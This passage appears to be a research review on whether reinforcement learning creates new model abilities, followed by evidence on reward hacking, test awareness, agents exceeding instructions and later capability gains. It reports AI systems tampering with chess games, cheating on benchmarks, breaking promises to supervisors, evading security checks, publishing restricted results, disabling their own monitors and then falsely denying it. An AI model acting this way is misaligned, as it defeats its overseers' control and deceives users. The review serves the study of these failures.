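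Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, which implies that about 38 cases went from solved to unsolved.

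The gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found. The main comparison does not include a model trained only on those solutions, so it cannot separate their effect from that of GRPO. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 with one attempt in this study, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If a token limit or a strict answer format lowered the starting scores, the models may have solved some of the new problems because they learned to present their answers better, not because they improved at mathematics.

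The argument that models gain new abilities by combining skills does not depend on a teacher. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on longer chains of operations that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. The trained models solved 22.6% of these chains at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Since 128 failures put the earlier success rate below about 2.3%, the rate on those chains rose by a factor of at least 25.

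Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the sampling budget, as the earlier arithmetic on chained steps showed. But the change is much larger than on the 29 grade-school problems, and the models were never rewarded for a chain. The main doubt is again about answer format, because Wang and colleagues required an exact match in the final answer. Some of the initial failures may have come from models that could apply the rules but wrote the result in the wrong form.

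Training also damaged some skills. The Llama and Gemma models became less accurate on some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly did not. This fits the crossing-curves account, in which training raises the average reward but lowers performance on particular problems.

### Luck, leaked problems and small experiments

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Language models do not guess uniformly, and 23% is well below the 61.6% that the 4B base model reached, so luck cannot explain the whole score. It could still explain a difference of a few points between two models. Luck probably favours the base model, because it gives more varied answers and so has more chances to hit the right number by accident. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave 9.4 different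 final answers on average and the trained model gave 8.0.

Models do sometimes give correct answers without valid reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem that requires using parallel lines and a right angle. The model wrote only "40", which was correct, and earned the full reward. Training on single problems of this difficulty sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse. Lucky answers can therefore inflate a base model's score at large k and teach bad habits during training.

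Grading the reasoning as well as the answer would help. The curriculum study cites work by Wen and colleagues that did this and found that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Wang and colleagues' invented systems also guard against lucky guesses. In one of them, the model adds two three-letter strings position by position, with A counting as 0 and the alphabet wrapping round after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. With 17,576 possible answers, 128 random guesses would find the right one less than 1% of the time.

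Leaked test problems could mislead in either direction. If a base model saw the answers during pretraining, a high score at large k might be partly recall, and the model would seem to have had the ability before reinforcement learning. If the answers leaked into the reinforcement-learning data, training would seem to create abilities. Zhang and colleagues removed the 2022 and 2023 exam problems from their training data. On one attempt, their 4B base model scored 8.9% on those exams and 11.2% on the 2024 and 2025 exams, which had less time to leak. That is mildly reassuring, although the exams may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues' systems again avoid most of the problem, since their rules and notation are unlikely to appear in pretraining data.

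Scale is harder to correct for. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they trained the 4B model they analysed in most detail for 460 steps. Wang and colleagues trained for only 100 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 62 points, compared with about 11 points for the 4B model. A finding that a small gain came mostly from existing ability may not hold for a gain several times larger.

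Du and colleagues saw a hint of this. When they continued training their 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps, its score with the lenient grader reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Formatting improved early, and correct answers increased more slowly. Their reported intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so chance could explain the gain in correct answers. Still, the timing of that gain fits the claim that short runs mostly improve formatting.

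### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues also investigated where in a response the gain arises. They ran the 4B base model and its trained version on the same partial solution and compared the token each ranked first. The base model sampled the next token as usual unless the two models disagreed, in which case the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens.

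| Condition | Correct on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own first choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
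| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Forcing the base model to open with "Alright" is a clear case of elicitation. The word contains no information about the problem, so any improvement must come from ability the model already had. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and adding the word "I" halved the effect, which is hard to explain unless chance played a part. But Zhang and colleagues cite separate work in which short openings also recovered much of the gain from training.

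Most of the gain came later in the response. With the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). Few of these choices were obvious signs of reflection. In successful solutions to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. Knowing when to stop and check seems to matter much more than the word itself, which fits what Kou and colleagues found.

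With steering, the base model could evidently do much of the work. It generated the other 96% of the tokens, and its average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. This suggests that reinforcement learning improved the model's choice of which step to take next more than its ability to carry out individual steps.

The experiment does not show that the base model could have made those choices, because the trained model decided both where to intervene and what to write. When the base model used its own first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 3.7 points lower. At 4% of tokens, a 6,000-token response would have about 240 interventions. Even with only two options for each, there would be 2²⁴⁰ combinations, far too many to search at random. Most of the rewordings probably made no difference, so far fewer choices may have mattered, but the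 experiment does not measure how many.

The small percentage is also less striking than it sounds, because much of any text is predictable and two competent models will rank the same token first at most positions. If a small model took a much larger model's tokens only where the two disagreed, it might also recover most of the larger model's advantage, but this wouldn't mean that the small model already had the larger one's ability. Running this comparison as a control would show whether sparse differences are special to reinforcement learning.

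Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry inside a model. Removing a set of internal features that the trained model needed for arithmetic cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing the same features on in the base model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from training. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Their method may have been too crude to recover more of the gain, but the result suggests that training improves, among other things, a model's ability to sustain a useful computation over a long answer.

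The mixture of the two models also complicates the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from scores at large k, because such scores can understate what a trained model learned. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the base model was almost as large but fell just short of significance. The trained model's choices were useful on problems that it often failed to solve alone, probably because its own answers had become too alike.

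### Agents that use tools

All of this evidence comes from models that answer without acting. An agent can gather information between steps, which some tasks require. For example, an agent that knows neither a film's director nor the director's nationality has to search for the film to find the name, then search for the name to find the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help.

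*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may use at most T rounds of tool interaction. With T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Raising k and T separately shows whether the agent benefits from more attempts or from more interaction.

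They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. One copy trained with GRPO on 200 questions, and another trained by imitating expert solutions to the same 200. They tested all three models on 100 problems of each of three types. Comparison questions need two searches that do not depend on each other, while in bridge questions, such as the one about the director, the second search depends on the result of the first. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 runs, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available:

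| Task type | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, specifically on tasks with dependent steps, but the counts are too small to support that. If training had no effect on the boundary, each problem that changed sides would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and six such problems would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Combining the two search tasks gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but choosing to combine the tasks after seeing the results weakens the evidence. The two search tasks also had the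 same counts, so these counts don't link the expansion to dependent steps.

The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. On bridge questions, the GRPO model solved nine problems that the imitation model did not, while the imitation model solved one that the GRPO model did not. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Both models had trained on the same questions, so the difference probably lies in how they learned. The GRPO model's advantage may come more from variety than from skill, since an agent that keeps repeating the same searches gains little from extra runs. In 64 runs on a bridge question, the imitation model tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the GRPO model.

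The GRPO result is hard to interpret because the trained model succeeded on 33.5% of single attempts at bridge questions, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model. GRPO rewards success on individual attempts, and developers use it to raise this rate, which it failed to do here. Zhai and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model losing reliability but gaining capability. It could also be the result of a weak training run that happened to make the agent's searches slightly more varied.

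Training did not teach the agent to search for longer either. Neither the untrained nor the GRPO models improved noticeably after two rounds of search. Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO shifted probability towards strategies the untrained model already used, especially ways of reasoning about the retrieved text that more often led to a correct answer. Yue and colleagues said something similar about mathematics, but the two teams draw opposite conclusions from it.

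An experiment with one search tool and ten paragraphs is weak evidence about an agent that spends hours on a software project. Large single-attempt gains on real software are also inconclusive, because the untrained agent might match them with more runs. When Brown and colleagues ran an unchanged model 250 times on each SWE-bench Lite issue, it solved 56% of the issues at least once. A trained agent would have to solve issues outside that 56% to show that training had expanded the range of issues it could solve. A proper test would run both agents hundreds of times on every issue and allow enough interaction in each run.

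### Degrees of reachability

Li and Liu keep the distinction between eliciting and creating ability, but argue that labels such as "reinforcement learning" and "imitation" do not decide which of the two has happened. They start from a common form of the training objective, in which the model earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting from the base model. For a given prompt, the best possible trade-off is

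q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use an equation of the same form to describe systems that balance energy against disorder, so Li and Liu call this a free-energy account.

The formula shows how a large jump can come from reweighting alone. Suppose the base model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal success rate is then 0.7% with β = 0.5, 13% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1. An ability that seemed absent can become highly reliable, even though the base model could already produce all the correct answers.

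In principle, the formula rules out only responses with zero probability. The practical limit is whether training ever encounters the response. Li and Liu therefore distinguish four situations, ordered from elicitation to creation, by how easily the base model can reach a behaviour within a given budget. They do not classify the studies discussed here, but the last column gives a plausible example of each:

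| Situation | What the base model does | What training needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces the behaviour regularly | Demonstrations or rewards that stabilise it | The 29 grade-school problems |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but within the sampling budget | A check that picks out the rare successes | AIME problems that take the base model 100 attempts |
| Barrier | Seldom gets through all the steps on the way | Search, tools, feedback on steps, or a teacher | Five-step chains in an invented algebra |
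| Unsupported | Has no usable chance of producing it | New information or more pretraining | Python programming for the GPT models that scored near zero on HumanEval |

On this account, imitation can create ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning may merely elicit existing ability if the model stays close to where it started. The curriculum method uses a teacher to help the model past a barrier, then uses rewards to make the new behaviour reliable. Asking what information each stage supplied is more useful than asking which one "created" the ability.

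The formula treats every prompt and response separately, but a neural network generalises, so rewarding one response can also change how likely others are. Wang and colleagues rewarded only single operations, yet chains of up to five operations became much more likely to succeed. Their training objective also had no penalty for drifting from the base model. Training can therefore make a behaviour reachable without ever sampling it, as long as it samples and rewards the behaviour's parts.

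Li and Liu acknowledge that reachability has no agreed measure. The number of attempts is the most natural scale. The untrained model solved the 29 grade-school problems about once in four attempts on average, while the algebra chains it failed 128 times probably needed more than 40 attempts per success, and possibly thousands. Yue and colleagues' "already there" and Wang and colleagues' "new" can describe the same change, measured with different numbers of attempts. They would disagree about the facts only if training made a task reliable that the base model could not complete in any feasible number of attempts.

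## Did what models choose to do change along with what they can do?

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more reliable at a task, whether or not the ability is new. The danger this poses depends partly on what the model is inclined to do. Training reinforces whatever the checker scores highly, which can include unintended ways of getting a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

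Some early evidence came from a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put models in losing positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the reasoning models o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after a hint that normal play would fail. But these models differ in much more than reasoning training, and a model has to be fairly skilled to notice that it can tamper with the game.

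METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating on more realistic work. An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was at least 30%, more than 43 times higher. Misunderstanding does not explain all of the cheating. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but it had not measured each model's overall rate.

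### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reasoning training in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem came with one incorrect test, so a model could pass every test only by writing code that gave a wrong answer.

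The trained model exploited the scoring more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the exploitation rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It roughly quadrupled in the three coding settings and rose by 43% in the other five.

The coding figure probably overstates the change in inclination, because it also reflects skill. To count as cheating on the programming problems, a model had to pass all the correct tests too, and in another coding setting the untrained models often got stuck before they had a chance to cheat. The 43% rise is better evidence, because several of the other settings require little skill. Some of the pairs are also imperfect comparisons. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so they are not strictly a before and after. The smallest increase came from OLMo-3, whose "before" model had already trained on the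 output of two reasoning models and may have picked up their behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. They studied checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that gave o3 its abilities, before any safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

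| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Without any documents, o3's late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, but the early one also did so well over 40% of the time, so this doesn't show that training taught o3 to break promises. The clearer change is in what the behaviour depended on.

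To check whether later checkpoints were simply absorbing the documents better, Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, and on conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its behaviour in the other conflicts changed much less. This is good evidence that the model shifted towards the grader specifically. The shift was clear on short Python problems and the promise task but uncertain on a benchmark of ordinary agentic coding, so it may not extend to all of a model's work.

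Rewarding cheating directly has a similar effect. On one of the style tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked o3's chain of thought during the same training run. On tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

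Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one scenario, where the model was under pressure to falsify records, it reasoned more and more about grading and oversight while its chains of thought stayed about the same length. The added awareness did not make it behave better, and in many scenarios the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose.

Safety training then had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, reasoning about oversight in the record-falsifying scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, reasoning about oversight rose to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose to 10.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that where such reasoning disappeared, the model may only have stopped writing it down.

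Reinforcement learning is not the only stage that matters. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty test to OLMo-3 at each stage of its training. The table shows the percentage of responses with any sign, usually a weak one, that the model thought it was being tested:

| Model | Base | After imitating worked responses | After preference training | Final reasoning model |
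|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Most of the increase in the smaller model came from imitation, while the larger one showed a further increase in the final stage, which included reinforcement learning. Since the imitation data for the 32B model came partly from reasoning models, some of the earlier increase could be an indirect effect of reinforcement learning on those models. Heidari and colleagues could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the base model's internal activity, so the model already represented something like this difference before later training made it more likely to mention it.

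### How much the setup matters

Telling a model not to cheat has surprisingly little effect on some tasks. METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the percentages of runs in which o3 planned to cheat:

| Added instruction | Planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
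| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the differences from the original prompt could easily be chance. But an instruction that eliminated most of the cheating would have shown up clearly.

Cheating is easier to reduce in other setups. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less on the programming problems. They also tested letting agents decline impossible tasks. When the prompt allowed an agent to skip a data-entry task with missing instructions, fabricated answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. An option to quit the programming problems worked less well. Across all the impossible tasks, these options strongly reduced cheating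 by OpenAI's models and Grok but did not reduce it in the other models.

All six models tested cheated more often on average when allowed to reason more, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

The evidence about the scaffold itself is less direct. METR's two sets of tasks used different scaffolds, which could account for some of the 43-fold difference in o3's cheating. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and they let the model see the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. A single reward-hacking rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the setup.

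### Newer models

The 2026 results do not show cheating rising steadily with ability. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a software benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's time-horizon tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. Of two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench found more cheating in more capable models, except Claude models, while SpecBench found less cheating in them.

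Cheating can also make a jump in agency look larger than it is. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

Developers can apparently also reduce misbehaviour. In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had changed both the grading during reinforcement learning and the pretraining data, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. OpenAI also warns that test awareness limits what such evaluations show. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a separate test by Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified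 data labels 0.17% of the time and Sol 0.36%. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* presents the results as less reassuring because Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. If a model hides its misbehaviour better, a lower count of detected cases is weaker evidence that it misbehaves less.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most direct account of models becoming more persistent. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment. A new model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then published results that its user had told it to share only internally, though the benchmark's instructions called for publication. In another, it tried to recover other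 systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security check.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. But forgetting can't explain the second case, because the model wrote that it was getting around the check.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Rogero reports that they had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months while training continued. Training would have reinforced those exploits if they raised the models' scores. By contrast, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking during the portion of o3's training that it studied.

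ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent switched off security alerts, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitor while moving a program, to match a reference version, and then falsely told the user it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had done better in OpenAI's simulation.

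These disclosures show that such behaviour happens outside artificial tests, but not how often or whether it is becoming more common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. A statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* acknowledges that the field has no clear standard for reporting such cases. A rise in reports could come from more agents, better detection or greater openness.

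### A new aim, over-persistence or greater competence?

Greater competence probably accounts for some of the change. An agent that cannot find a way around a restriction will look obedient, and o3 was already willing to break promises early in its training. But competence alone does not explain why o3 came to favour the grader over both users and leadership, while its behaviour changed much less when users and leadership were in conflict with each other.

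Over-persistence learned from rewards is a natural explanation for many of the incidents. If training rewards finishing a task and rarely penalises overstepping, an agent may learn to treat restrictions as obstacles. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, explains the long-running model's behaviour in much the same way. Over-persistence would also explain why allowing an agent to give up sometimes reduces cheating. It fits other evidence less well. Reasoning training raised cheating in at least one of two settings that consisted of a single multiple-choice question, which gives a model no long task to persist at. Scientific American reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, although some of the prompts were misconfigured. Persistence at a coding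 task also does not easily explain why a model would make a false statement to the user afterwards.

The experiments on o3 are the best evidence for a new aim, because they changed the model's beliefs about the grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. But a habit of working out what the grader checks, learned on coding tasks and triggered by similar ones, would produce the same results without a general desire for reward. That habit is still a change in inclination, and reinforcement learning probably strengthened it in o3. It is much less certain that the habit caused the 2026 incidents, since they involved later models for which OpenAI has not published comparable checkpoint experiments.

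The explanation matters for safety testing. If the problem is mostly over-persistence, clearer limits and an acceptable way to stop should help. If a model behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, it could pass safety tests but behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

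## Can a test today bound what the same model will do with later tools and training?

Even if a model performs as well as it can on a test, it may perform better a year later with the same weights. Developers usually test for dangerous abilities around the time of release. Afterwards, users build better scaffolds, customers pay for more attempts or longer reasoning, and the developer may train the model further. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, other people can train the model too, and nobody can recall it.

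A test score is a lower limit on what the model could eventually do. To set an upper limit, evaluators also have to estimate how much later improvements could add. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if necessary. If the weights are published, a single estimate has to hold for as long as anyone uses them.

### What cheap improvements were worth in 2023

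Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt at such an estimate. They sorted improvements made after pretraining into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with its compute-equivalent gain:

| Kind of improvement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training GPT-3 to use a web browser | More than 13 on long factual questions | 0.01% of training compute |
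| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times the compute per answer |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times the compute per answer |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% of training compute, 200 times the compute per answer |
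| Better data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | More than 67 on hard mathematics | 10% of training compute |

The figure for prompting comes from PaLM, which Google trained in several sizes on the same 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the 540-billion-parameter model took about 9 times (540/62) as much compute as the 62-billion-parameter one. Prompting the smaller model to reason step by step improved its GSM8K score by more than switching to the larger model did. The prompt therefore helped at least as much as a ninefold increase in the training compute Google actually used.

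The gain was probably smaller than a ninefold increase in compute would produce if used well. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

Multiplying the three mathematics gains in the table (9 × 26 × 67, or about 15,700) would overstate their combined effect, because the improvements fix some of the same mistakes. If step-by-step reasoning already corrects an arithmetic error, a verifier cannot correct it again. On GSM8K, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 5 from the cleaned papers alone, and about 6 when the model also answers many times and submits its most common answer. On a set of science questions, adding repeated answering in the same way raised the gain from 5 to 12. They suspect that returns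 diminish in general, but few studies have measured improvements both separately and together.

The measure also cannot be applied to many agents, because no amount of pretraining compute would let a language model without tools run an experiment or browse a website, which a scaffold can let it do. Tests for dangerous autonomy often need to cover these abilities.

The estimates are more useful for judging who could improve a model. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. At that price, an improvement that takes 1% of the training compute costs $500,000, and one that takes 0.01% costs $5,000. Far more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended testing models with the best improvements available and treating the result as a lower limit. They also recommended a safety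 buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

### Recovering an ability that someone has hidden

A developer can anticipate some later gains by lightly fine-tuning the model before testing it. Greenblatt and colleagues showed when this works by using password-locked models, which behave like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password.

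Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models with a different password for each subject or type of problem. Fine-tuning on good answers in one area usually unlocked the others too, although results on multiple-choice questions varied between subjects. This is encouraging for testers, who rarely have demonstrations of the exact task they are worried about.

When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model performed better than Llama-7B but often far below its hidden level. The same problem would arise with a model better than any available expert, since nobody could write demonstrations at its level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this problem also weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which relied partly on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

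Rewards can replace demonstrations if the model sometimes succeeds. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability at writing and criticising code. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. Models locked into producing random text did not recover at all, because training had nothing to reinforce.

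Abilities that no one has deliberately hidden may be harder to bring out than deliberately hidden ones. In a small-scale test, models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out.

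Even perfect recovery would answer only part of the question, because these experiments concern abilities that the right prompt could already bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what tools, scaffolds or a large training run would add.

### How much headroom do current agents have?

Agents leave some ability unused because they stop too soon. In one 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's taste in poems from a limited number of scores. The more scores it was allowed, the smaller the share it used. Telling it that near-perfect results were possible made it learn more from each score, and handing its notes to a fresh copy whenever it tried to submit kept the work going longer. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the final result.

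Ordering the agent to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 runs, it eventually reported that it had run out of useful ideas, although on average it had used less than half of its supply. A tester who relied on these reports would underestimate what the agent could do. The prompt gave the agent a fact it could not have known, that the task was learnable, but any user can make the same claim, true or not. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this kind of task.

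A model may also be able to improve its own scaffold. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit only for completed levels and deductions for using more actions than people need.

Each model wrote a scaffold from scratch, played five games with it, studied the records and rewrote the code, then repeated the process once. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on 20 other games not used in the revisions. They did 27 runs in total, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

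The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games but by only 2.80 points on the held-out games, where the starting average was 24.5 and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35. Two-thirds of the apparent improvement did not carry over, and the rest could be chance. Scores on the held-out games rose in 15 of the 27 runs and fell in 12. In one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7 and halved the score.

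An upper limit should reflect the best runs rather than the average, however, because someone who wants a stronger agent can build several and keep the best. Nine of the 27 runs gained more than five points. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the tests for one run with a large gain and again measured an improvement, of 31 points (10 to 52). The models never chose to keep an earlier version of their scaffold, even when it was better. Always using the version that scored highest on the practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), although Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results. The experiment cost at least $18,000, or about $670 per run, so many people could afford dozens of attempts.

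Human engineers have achieved much higher scores with the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple scaffold that preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations, two settings that OpenAI credits with tripling its scores. In scaffolds that people refined by hand, Sol and Claude Opus 5 reach 100. The scaffolds that Opus 5 built for itself averaged about 40 on the held-out games at the same reasoning setting. The scores of 100 may not carry over to new games, since the teams had access to the public games while developing their scaffolds. Even so, a tester who used only a simple scaffold would have missed most of what these models could do on this benchmark.

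An earlier system produced a much larger gain from automated search. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a basic coding scaffold and had the resulting agent edit its own code 80 times, without changing the model's weights. The program kept an archive of every version that could still edit code, including those that scored badly. For each edit, it picked a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version read the records of its test runs, proposed a new feature and added it. The best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks tested, up from 20%.

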